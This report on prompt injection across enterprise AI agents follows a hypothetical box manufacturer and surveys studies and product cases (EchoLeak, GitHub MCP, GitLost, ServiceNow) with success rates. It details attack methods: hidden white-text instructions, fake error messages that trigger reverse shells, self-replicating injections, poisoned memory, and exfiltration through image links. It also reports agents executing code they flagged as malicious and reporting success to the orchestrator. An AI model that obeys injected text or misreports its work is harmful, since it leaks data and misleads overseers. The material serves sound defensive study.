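# Prompt injection and data-flow controls between AI agents and models in the enterprise

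## What is prompt injection, and what do agents and models send each other inside a company?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, and the model follows them instead of, or as well as, its operator's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside posted the first examples he drew on. At the time, the damage was usually a silly or embarrassing reply.

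Companies have since started using agents, software in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out with tools that, for example, query a database or send an email. They now connect these agents to mailboxes, contract files, accounts and other agents. An injected instruction that once would have spoiled a translation can now cause an agent to move money or disclose a contract.

### How a harness builds the model's input

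A model can open a mailbox or run a query only through a harness, the ordinary code around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first sends the model provider's server a list of items. The server puts a system message at the top, then descriptions of the available tools, then the developer's standing instructions. Messages about permissions and the working environment follow, and the user's request comes last. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. System ranks highest, followed by developer, user and assistant, which is the role for the model's own earlier output. The model then produces either an answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output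 to the list and sends the whole list again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools.

A document fetched by a tool is added to the same list as the operator's instructions and stays there. Each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a PDF opened at the second step is still in the input at the twentieth. The exception is compaction, where the harness replaces a long history with a shorter one. Early versions of Codex had the model summarize the history, and a model with the PDF in its input may well include some of the PDF in its summary.

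Before the model processes any of this, software converts it all into a single sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The roles affect how the model weighs a passage, but no code outside the model stops a low-ranking passage from changing the output. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt and only predict the next token.

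His title refers to an older attack on databases. A careless program pastes whatever a visitor types as a username into a database command, so an attacker can type a "username" that ends the command early and adds another one, for example to delete a table. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately, so the database engine never interprets the username as a command, whatever it contains.

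In 2022 Willison hoped that language models could have an equivalent of SQL's parameterised query, with one field for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already had a model with separate fields of that kind, but text in the data field could still take it over. Goodside tried wrapping the data in quotation marks in a fixed format, and another programmer soon found an input that appeared to defeat the wrapping. By April 2023 Willison thought that a true equivalent of the parameterised query was extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of these models. David C similarly warns that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. This argument is based on how models work rather than on measurements, so it doesn't establish how often a well-trained model will obey the wrong text, but it does imply that training can guarantee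 a low rate at best.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker is the person using the model. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and output a taunt. The model output the taunt, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain tricks. Willison used the same method to make the model print the prompt its developer had written, which a company might well regard as a trade secret.

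Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker need not be the user. In an indirect prompt injection attack, instructions placed in content that a model reads change what the model does. Without directly accessing the system, the attacker writes a web page, a shared file or an email and waits for someone else's software to fetch it.

Greshake and colleagues listed several ways to get malicious instructions to a model. An attacker can leave text on a public page, email it to an assistant that processes incoming mail, or trick a user into copying and pasting it. In their tests with the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser, text on a page worked even when it was invisible to the human reader. A short first instruction can also tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which leaves little for a filter to find in the original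 document. The team demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built with GPT-4. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attacks were feasible, but the team gave no success rates.

Someone who attacks a chatbot directly can mostly obtain only what their own account already allows. An indirect attacker can use the access of whoever runs the agent, which is more serious for a company. The source of each piece of text therefore matters. Untrusted content is text or other data that someone without authority over the task could have written or altered. Even an email from an honest supplier of twenty years is untrusted, because the supplier has no authority over the company's agents and someone else may have taken over the supplier's mailbox.

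### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, was stored in the same directory as the company's billing file. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to that directory so it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output.

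One user, who had no permission to access the billing file, gave its name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler did have permission, so the operating system let it open the file, and the output overwrote the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that has authority and is misled by a party that lacks it. In Hardy's account, the compiler was misled because it had two sources of authority, the operators and the user, and no way to state which one it was relying on. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Users must supply a capability for the file they want written, so they cannot direct the compiler to a file they have no right to write to.

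David C recommends thinking of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, but with the large reservation that a language model is "inherently confusable", whereas engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy. The compiler's code had separate places for statistics and debugging output, so Hardy could attach a different authority to each. A model receives everything in one input, with no boundary between the employer's authority and the supplier's text. Engineers can still limit what the harness will carry out on the model's behalf, and David C emphasizes this most. Where a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

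### A company whose agents handle suppliers' emails

Consider a manufacturer that buys cardboard boxes from several competing suppliers. Four agents handle the correspondence:

- The intake agent reads suppliers' emails and opens the attachments.
- The orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and passes the parts to other agents, assigns the work.
- The records agent queries the contracts database and the ledger.
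- The correspondence agent sends mail from the company's address.

Staff look at unusual cases and do not read every message.

A supplier emails a PDF with a quotation for next year and asks in the message when its current contract ends and whether the company has paid the March invoice. The intake agent's harness extracts the text of the PDF and sends it, with the email, to a model, which summarizes them as a quotation and two questions from this supplier. The orchestrator receives the summary and instructs the records agent to look up both answers. The records agent's model writes two queries, and the harness runs them. The results show that the contract ends in December and that the company paid the invoice on 12 April. The orchestrator passes both facts to the correspondence agent, which writes and sends a polite reply.

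That is the legitimate task. But the last page of the PDF also contains a line in white type on a white background. It states that, to complete the quotation, the assistant must include the prices the company currently pays other suppliers for the same boxes.

The supplier has no right to those prices. The records agent can read them all, because the company's buyers regularly ask it to compare contracts, and the correspondence agent can write to any supplier. The prices could therefore leave the company without anyone breaking a password or exceeding a permission, if the agents treated the white text as part of the job. That depends on whether an instruction can still take effect after passing from one agent to the next.

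Even without an attacker, an agent may be able to do things that nobody authorised. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoices moving. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but the company never decided to sign that contract.

### What MCP and A2A do

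Two open standards cover much of the traffic between such components. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, connects agents to tools and data sources. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host application opens a separate connection to each server, and the servers offer tools, data and ready-made prompts. The host keeps the full conversation and sends each server only the context it needs. This limits what a server can learn about the conversation, but does not by itself limit what the server's reply can do once it is in the model's input. A2A, or Agent2Agent, lets agents discover one another and exchange tasks. An agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its skills, address and security requirements. Another agent can then send it a message or open a task, follow the progress and collect the result. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, imagine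 a restaurant manager's agent that checks the restaurant's stock through MCP and arranges an urgent order with suppliers' agents through A2A. The manager's agent cannot see how a supplier's agent does the work. Both projects report wide use. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) report close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits, and Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) claims that more than 150 organisations support A2A.

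### Four kinds of flow

The boxes example contains four kinds of data flow, and they differ in who controls the two ends.

| Flow | What it carries | Who operates each end |
|---|---|---|
| External content to agent | The supplier's email and PDF, white text included | The supplier, or whoever controls its mailbox, writes it; the company runs the intake agent |
| Agent to model | Instructions, tool descriptions and the history so far; an answer or a tool request comes back | The company usually runs the harness; often an outside provider runs the model |
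| Agent to tool | A query or a command, such as a contract number or an email to send; results come back | The company runs the agent; the company or a software vendor runs the tool |
| Agent to agent | Summaries, assigned tasks and results, by message, shared memory or shared file | The company runs both ends here; with A2A another firm may run the far one |

The flow of data from an agent to its model is easy to overlook because the two look like a single product to a user. OpenAI distinguishes between two arrangements. In the first, the enterprise runs the agent and manages its credentials and access controls, while the provider only runs the model on the data it receives. In the second, the provider also runs the harness, and the enterprise decides who may use the agent and which data it may reach. Even a harness on a company laptop may send prompts, retrieved documents and tool results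 to a remote model. If the manufacturer uses a hosted model, each contract price that the records agent looks up goes to the provider before any other agent receives it.

Tool results deserve the same suspicion as email. The description fields in a company's own ledger, for example, may hold text that someone copied from a supplier's invoice. Model Context Protocol maintainers advise assuming that anything a tool treats as external may be a source of untrusted content.

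The flows also differ in form, which affects how easily a rule can check them. A tool call has named fields, such as the tool, the contract number and the recipient. A message between agents can contain almost anything. Agentic AI Foundation documentation describes an A2A message as a set of parts that may be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. When a price reaches the correspondence agent in a paragraph of prose, nothing shows that it came from a competitor's contract unless the software labeled the data on the way.

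Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending data out. The Model Context Protocol maintainers add that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session and can't be assessed from any single server. The manufacturer has split the three capabilities among three agents. The intake agent reads what outsiders write, the records agent holds the prices and the correspondence agent can send mail. But the messages they exchange through the orchestrator recombine these capabilities.

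## How does an injected instruction pass from one agent to another?

In the manufacturer's system, only the intake agent reads the supplier's PDF. The white text can affect the other agents only if the intake agent passes it on in something it writes, or if they later open the same file. Each passage from one agent to the next is a hop. The instruction can still work if it is reworded along the way. For example, if a summary lists other suppliers' prices among the things this supplier wants, the orchestrator may ask the records agent for them.

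### Through a summary or an answer

The intake agent's model should summarize the email as a quotation and two questions. Suppose it treats the white text as part of the quotation and lists a third request, for the competitors' prices. The orchestrator then receives only the intake agent's account of what the supplier needs, without the PDF or the white text.

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which an orchestrator directed one agent that queried a staff database and another that sent email. The database had a public table and a private one containing Social Security numbers. The attacker could write in one text field of the public table but could not read the private table. When an employee with full access asked an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in, the database agent read the attacker's text. The attack counted as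 a success only if that agent then fetched the numbers, the orchestrator passed them on, and the email agent sent them to the attacker's address.

The team wrote ten attack texts, each with and without the database's table names. They combined these with five questions and three database sizes and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs on each of five models. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers about once in 4 to 9 questions, depending on the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about once in 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 about once in 17 to 56. o4-mini leaked them once in all 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Hiding the table names from the attacker made only a modest difference.

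The database's access control worked correctly throughout. It let the agent read the private table because the person asking had permission, which makes this another confused deputy problem. The rates apply only to questions that retrieve the poisoned record, so the risk to a real company also depends on how often that happens. Naik and colleagues point out that if each person at a 100-person firm asked one such question a day, even a rate of one in 500 could cause a leak within five days.

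An attacker can also try to stop the agents from paraphrasing. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes how Unit 42, a security team at Palo Alto Networks, attacked a demonstration application on Bedrock, Amazon's service for building agents. In the application, a supervisor (Bedrock's name for an orchestrator) directed three specialised agents. The team posed as an ordinary user of the chat window, so this was direct injection. They first worked out how the application routed requests and got the supervisor to describe the agents under it. They then told the supervisor to forward a message unaltered to one of those agents, which opened a fraudulent ticket requesting a refund for the attacker. Unit 42 gives no success rates. It ran the attacks with Bedrock's protections switched off, and Bedrock's built-in filter for prompt attacks stopped all of them when the team enabled it.

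### Through a false error or status report

Agents also send each other status information, such as reports that a file would not open or that a permission is missing. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls this metadata, to distinguish it from the content the agents were asked to handle. An orchestrator relies on this metadata to decide which agent to call next.

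The supplier's PDF could exploit this without asking for prices. It could contain a passage that looks like an error message from the document reader and claims that the quotation will open only after another agent takes a certain step. If the intake agent reports this as the result of its own work, the orchestrator will treat it as a technical problem and look for an agent that can solve it.

Triedman and colleagues tried this on three open-source multi-agent frameworks: MetaGPT, Crew AI, and AutoGen with three kinds of orchestrator. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although the Gemini models did not work with Crew AI. In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page. Fake error messages on the page led the agents to download and run a file that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the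 victim's computer. The team used three styles of error message and two wordings of the user's request, with ten trials for each variant.

Averaged over models, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. These averages are approximate, because the plain means of the per-model rates in the same table range from 49% to 77%. Three established indirect-injection templates, which simply told the agent what to do, succeeded in at most 1% of trials.

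When a user openly asked for a reverse shell, systems running GPT-4o never produced one and refused 72% of the time. But with the false errors, they ran the malicious code in 58% to 90% of trials. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection if the request reaches it as a file that needs opening.

The agents also failed to pass on or follow warnings about malicious code. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote a warning in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the shell, so the file-reading agent wrote one with a comment that nobody should execute it, and a third agent executed it.

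All four models date from 2024, and every system tested included an agent that could run code. The manufacturer has no such agent, so a false error there could at worst cause an unwanted query or email. Although the measured rates therefore don't apply to the manufacturer, the method of redirecting an orchestrator does, which is why the conditions under which one agent should act on another's request matter.

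### Through text that asks each reader to copy it

The longer the chain, the more likely an agent is to drop the white text, so the attacker can add a request that every agent include the text in whatever it writes. The intake agent would then copy it into the summary, and the orchestrator would copy it into its assignment. The records agent would add the prices, and the correspondence agent would send them.

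In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their injected text had four parts: a demand to drop the original task, instructions for particular agents, a space for collecting data, and a request to pass everything on to the next agent. For each of three kinds of attack, they paired 120 user requests with poisoned emails, PDFs and web pages, making 360 pairs. They tested data theft separately. For comparison, they used a text that asked only the first agent to pass on a command.

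When all the agents shared the full message history, the copying text did better in most cases, by about 14% with GPT-4o and roughly threefold with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The exception was data theft with more than three agents, where the simpler text did slightly better, probably because copying gave each agent extra work to get wrong. When agents saw only part of the history, the copying text's success fell by about 20%, because a single agent that ignored it stopped it from spreading. Under the same condition, the simpler text rarely got past the second agent.

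Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town in which agents running GPT-4o met in random pairs. In a town of 50, the injected text reached everyone by about the eleventh turn if it also manipulated the score that determined which memories an agent retrieved, and died out if it didn't.

An injected instruction can spread by email between different people's assistants. Triedman and colleagues describe an experiment by Cohen and colleagues (2025) in a simulated company where each assistant searched old messages while drafting new ones. An assistant that retrieved the malicious message copied it into the new email, where the recipient's assistant could later retrieve it. How well this worked depended on the model and the search settings.

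More recent evidence is mixed. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), OpenAI has reported that injections that copy themselves into emails, files and Slack messages emerged while it was training its models against attacks, and that they had no effect outside simulated tool calls. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how ideas spread among six coding agents over 30 turns each. They used another model to evolve persuasive texts and placed one in the first agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea.

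An idea about the supremacy of AI over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, a Qwen 3.5 model and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more widely. Spread fell sharply when the first agent could reach the rest only through one intermediary, and a short warning in the agents' instructions nearly stopped it. Getting an agent to adopt a belief through persistent messages is harder than getting one extra item into a list of requests, so the low rates are only partly reassuring for the manufacturer.

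### Through shared memory and files

Many agents keep notes between sessions and load them at the start of the next. Suppose the intake agent notes that this supplier expects competitors' prices with each quotation, and saves the note in a file that the correspondence agent also reads. Next month someone asks for a routine reply to the supplier. The PDF is no longer in any agent's input, but the note is, and it looks like something the company knows about its supplier.

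Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents whose behaviour depends on text files in a workspace. They tried to make an agent write new instructions into its main configuration file, run the attacker's command after a restart, and pass the instructions to other agents. They delivered the attack through a web page, a "skill" package that adds abilities to an agent, or a direct message. They ran 50 trials for each combination of the three routes, three commands and five models, for a total of 2,250.

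All three steps succeeded in 63% of trials. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5, and from 51% for web pages to 82% for skill packages. In a separate test of 90 infections, no agent removed the instructions during five restarts. Some agents declined to run the attacker's command but still passed the text on, so an administrator who checked only for harmful actions would miss them.

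Zhang and colleagues also followed 90 chains for up to five hops. Skill packages passed each hop 96% of the time and web pages 86%, because each new agent received an identical file. Direct messages passed 74% of the time. Each agent had to write the text out again, and the wording weakened from a coordinator's directive to a peer's suggestion.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated 36 workplaces and households, running each twice with each of four models. The assistants had separate owners, private memories and no way to message each other, so an instruction could pass between them only through documents that people shared. An assistant read a poisoned report, kept an instruction from it in memory, and put that instruction in the next document its owner requested.

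| Model | Reached one assistant | Second hop | Third hop | Fourth hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 57% | 40% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 67% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 93% | 93% | 76% |

Each percentage is the share of runs in which the attacker's goal got at least that far. Some chains stopped only because the simulation ended. A few widely read files caused many of the infections. In a larger simulation with 30 assistants, one file caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run and kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could read the file again.

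In these trials, the remembered instruction told each assistant to send new documents to an outside service, which put a fresh copy of the full injected text into them. Without the service, the text degraded at every hop. A company that blocks connections to unknown servers would cut off access to this service. Developing a text that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs, and the team gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. Optimising a text for each model and being able to restore its wording along the way may explain why *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports much more spread than Papadopoulos and colleagues found.

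Memory can acquire harmful instructions without an outside attacker. Willison highlights an OpenAI report of models in training that subverted themselves by writing instructions into the summaries they produced during compaction. A rule that treats only external documents as untrusted would not cover those summaries.

### Through descriptions of tools and agents

An agent chooses a tool partly by reading a description written by the tool's supplier. If the manufacturer installs a currency converter from an unknown developer, the developer could have written in the description that the converter needs the full contract record to work accurately. The records agent might then supply the record even if no one has opened a suspicious email.

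In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) examined the December 2024 version of the MCP specification. A server declares what it can do when it connects, and the protocol gives the host application no way to verify this. They also object to sampling, which lets a server request output from the host's model, because the server can label its text as coming from the user. None of the three host applications they checked displayed the text's true origin.

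Researchers ran 847 attack scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and compared MCP with direct connections to the same tools. Attacks that used one server's output to misuse another server succeeded 61.3% of the time through MCP and 19.7% without it. Attacks through MCP's sampling feature succeeded 58% to 72% of the time, depending on the model. The tests used older models and an early version of the protocol, so the size of the difference may have changed.

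A remote agent's A2A Agent Card creates a similar opening because the agent's operator writes it. An outside operator could falsely claim expertise in packaging contracts and get an orchestrator to send its agent contract questions. But Maloyan and Namiot tested MCP servers, so their rates do not measure how often an orchestrator would assign a task because of a false card.

### Over a long session with a remote agent

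Suppose a supplier replaces its email account with an A2A agent. The manufacturer's orchestrator asks for a quotation, and the supplier's agent replies with a question about quantities, then one about delivery, and later one about what the manufacturer currently pays. Each reply stays in the orchestrator's input. Unlike a PDF, the supplier's agent can adapt its next message to the orchestrator's last answer. This technique, called session smuggling, can place an extra instruction among many legitimate turns.

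Tests suggest that the extra turns help an attacker. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports trials on a main agent that coordinated others through A2A. One injected prompt failed in all five trials, but when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times, it extracted sensitive information in three of five. A second prompt failed in all five. Five trials are too few to give reliable success rates, but AgentWorm showed the same tendency on a larger scale. Its infected agent could converse for up to eight turns and make up to three attempts. Counting all the attempts instead of only the first raised the success rate from 54% to 78% with DeepSeek-V3.2, from 22% to 40% with Kimi-K2.5, and from 48% to 56% with GLM-5.

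### Does every extra agent add risk?

Each added agent is another reader that an attacker might influence, and it often brings another tool. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks with one hostile server succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server and 78.3% of the time when it was one of five. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 31.2% success rate across 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system, but an overall rate for one system cannot be used to tell how much any one agent contributed.

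Naik and colleagues varied the number of agents. The table gives the expected number of questions that attackers who did not know the table names would ask before a successful attack on the medium-sized database. Lower numbers mean more risk.

| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator | With an email agent too | With report and calendar agents too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
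| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 46 | 34 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 41 | 20 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 250 | 500 | No success | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | 450 | No success | No success |

As the system grew, risk rose with the two GPT-4.1 models, fell with o4-mini, and followed no steady pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison is imperfect because the first two set-ups had no email agent, so the attacker instead tried to get the private data copied into the public table. Even so, the results show that more agents don't always mean more risk.

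An intermediate agent can stop an instruction by leaving it out of the message it passes on. For example, a summary limited to the quotation's price and delivery date would omit a request about competitors. An agent may also recognise the attack, or repeat it so vaguely that the next agent doesn't act on it. In a group-chat test in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, one agent revealed a secret and the two others did not repeat it. Lee and Tiwari's partial message histories had a similar effect, since an agent could act only on what the previous agent had passed on.

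The same rewriting can make an instruction more dangerous. Naik and colleagues combined the most resistant model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, with the weakest, GPT-4.1-mini. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the other agents, attacks succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions, because the weaker model had paraphrased the attacker's text in a way that hid its purpose. When the models were swapped, attacks succeeded at most once in 84 questions and never succeeded in four of six settings. For the manufacturer, this suggests putting the most resistant model in the intake agent, where the original wording is still available, rather than in the orchestrator.

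Dividing the work can hide a harmful purpose too. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which one agent retrieves sensitive material, another rewrites it and a third sends it out. Each step looks reasonable to the agent that performs it. In the paper's undefended system, harmful tasks succeeded 69.3% of the time on average across four benchmarks. That figure includes harmful requests from users as well as injected ones, so it doesn't measure how far an injection spreads. In the boxes example, neither the records agent nor the correspondence agent sees the PDF that connects their tasks. The records agent sees a price comparison like those the buyers often request, and the correspondence agent sees a reply that needs some figures.

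### A calculation for three hops

Suppose the white text must get from the intake agent to the orchestrator, then to the records agent, and then to the correspondence agent. The chance that it completes all three hops is always the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first succeeded, multiplied by the chance of the third given that both earlier ones did. The simplifying assumption is that the hops are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next.

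*Share-Borne AI Virus* provides numbers to try. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the chance of the first hop was 0.80, and the team estimated a constant chance of 0.71 for each later one. Three hops then give:

0.80 × 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.40

The text would get through about 40% of the time, which is also the share of runs in which it reached the third hop. This agreement is limited evidence, because the team estimated the 0.71 from those same runs. They also counted a run if the text reached the third hop through any of several chains, whereas the manufacturer's agents form a single chain. The outside service restored the text at each hop, which made a constant rate more plausible than it would be for a supplier's PDF.

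If the hops are not independent, an attack's chance of completing all of them can be higher or lower than the product of the success rates for each hop. When all the agents use the same model, a text that deceives one may well deceive the rest. If 70% of attack texts deceive the model every time and 30% never do, then 70% complete three hops, while assuming independence gives 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

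Rewording can also weaken an instruction as it passes between agents. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how one agent's preferences as an evaluator influenced others along a chain. It didn't test injected instructions, but its results show how much hops can differ. In one run, the coefficients for what each hop passed on were 0.254, 0.113 and 0.191, which multiply to about 0.0055. Assuming that every hop matched the first would have given 0.016, about three times too much.

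The attacker can also send more than one email. If each has a 40% chance of working and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will work about 92% of the time. But attempts, like hops, may not be independent. Claude Sonnet 4 leaked nothing in 3,000 runs of the email attack in OMNI-LEAK, so sending it the same texts again would probably achieve little. In the small A2A trial, however, a prompt that had failed worked when it was repeated.

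## What has happened in products that companies use?

In most experiments on how instructions spread, researchers attacked systems they had built themselves. Other researchers have tested products that companies already use, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub and ServiceNow. The cases below are their demonstrations, not thefts by criminals. The vendors could fix some of the problems with a patch but left others for customers to address in their settings.

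### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's messages and documents. It relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the harness searches for material that matches a question and adds it to the model's input. That material can include an outsider's email, even if the employee who asked has never opened it.

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, exploited this in an attack they called EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how a single email from a sender with no login to the victim's systems was enough. The attack evaded a Microsoft classifier meant to catch injected instructions and a second safeguard that redacted links. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attacker could obtain any data in Copilot's context, which is whatever the harness had placed in the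 model's input.

EchoLeak sent private data out through a web address. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains the general method, which researchers had already used against a dozen products. The attacker injects text instructing the model to find private data and put it in the address of a link to the attacker's server. When someone clicks the link, the server logs the address, including the data. EchoLeak worked without a click. One way to do this is to use an image, because software that displays an image automatically requests it from its address.

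Suppose a buyer at the box manufacturer asks such an assistant about next year's packaging costs. The harness retrieves a supplier's email, which contains hidden instructions, along with the contracts of two competitors. The model answers the question and adds an image whose address includes the competitors' prices. The buyer sees a useful answer, perhaps with a broken image below it.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers did not have to install anything because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, according to Information Security Buzz. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no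 evidence of malicious use. Microsoft told customers that attackers had not accessed their data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Customers have to rely largely on Microsoft for that assurance because it operates the service.

### Public issues and private code

GitHub stores software projects in repositories. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a typical public repository, but only approved people can read a private repository. If an agent has access to both, an outsider can write instructions in a public issue that lead the agent to copy private data into the public repository.

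Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a prompt injection attack using GitHub's official MCP server and Anthropic's Claude Desktop application. The team set up an account with several private repositories and one public one, then posted an issue containing instructions on the public repository. The account's owner asked the agent, which ran Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent followed the instructions and copied data from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public one, where anyone could read about the owner's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

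The GitHub MCP server worked as designed. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that it gave the agent access to private data because it acted through the user's own account. Invariant Labs therefore concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem just by patching the server.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to approve each tool call, so a careful user could have refused the one that fetched private data. But the researchers suspect that many people choose "Always Allow", according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, though they did not measure how many.

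Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs and limiting each session to one repository. A rule outside the model can enforce the one-repository limit by comparing the repository named in each tool call with those named in earlier calls. In the demonstration, this rule would have blocked the first request for private data, regardless of how the model responded to the issue. It would also block a developer who legitimately wanted to copy a fix from one project to another. Invariant Labs develops software that enforces such rules, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them, but readers can check the reasoning without buying the software.

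In July 2026 another company, Noma Security, disclosed a similar leak in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, but this one did not depend on anyone asking an agent a question. GitHub had introduced the feature that February, according to SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, such as sorting new issues, and an agent does it when a chosen event occurs. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) explains that the vulnerable workflow started when someone assigned an issue.

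Noma called the attack GitLost. The attacker only had to post an issue on a public repository and needed no access to the organisation that owned it, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The agent read the issue, fetched material from a private repository and published it in a public comment on the same issue.

Press accounts differ on what kind of problem this was. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treats it as a security defect in the product. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to a badly configured workflow. GitHub's response fits the second view. Forkast reports that GitHub updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but issued neither a CVE identifier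 nor a formal advisory.

Both descriptions are partly right. The leak required a workflow with permission to read private repositories, which an administrator can revoke. But that permission was dangerous only because the agent could also follow a stranger's instructions and post publicly. The new documentation helps people who are about to create a workflow, but each organisation still has to find the risky workflows it already runs.

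### ServiceNow agents that recruited one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as a ticket reporting a broken laptop. Its Now Assist agents can read and act on these tickets. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an instruction in a ticket could make one agent recruit another that had more powerful tools. Among these products, this is the clearest example of an injected instruction moving between agents.

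Costello created a user account that could open tickets but not read other people's. From that account, he opened a ticket and wrote in its description that any agent reading it must first copy the description of a second, confidential ticket into this one. He added that if the agent could not do this itself, it could look for other agents that could.

An administrator then asked an agent to categorize the first ticket. This agent's job was only to read and summarize tickets, but another agent on its team could read and change records. Now Assist found the second agent and gave it the work. Costello's low-privileged user could then open his own ticket and read the confidential text copied into it.

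ServiceNow's access control had correctly prevented that user from opening the confidential ticket. The agents could open it because they ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the task, so they were also confused deputies. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

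Three default settings made the recruitment possible:

- The available language models supported agent discovery, the feature that lets agents find one another.
- Now Assist automatically put agents in the same team if administrators deployed them to the same chat channel.
- It also marked each newly published agent as discoverable.

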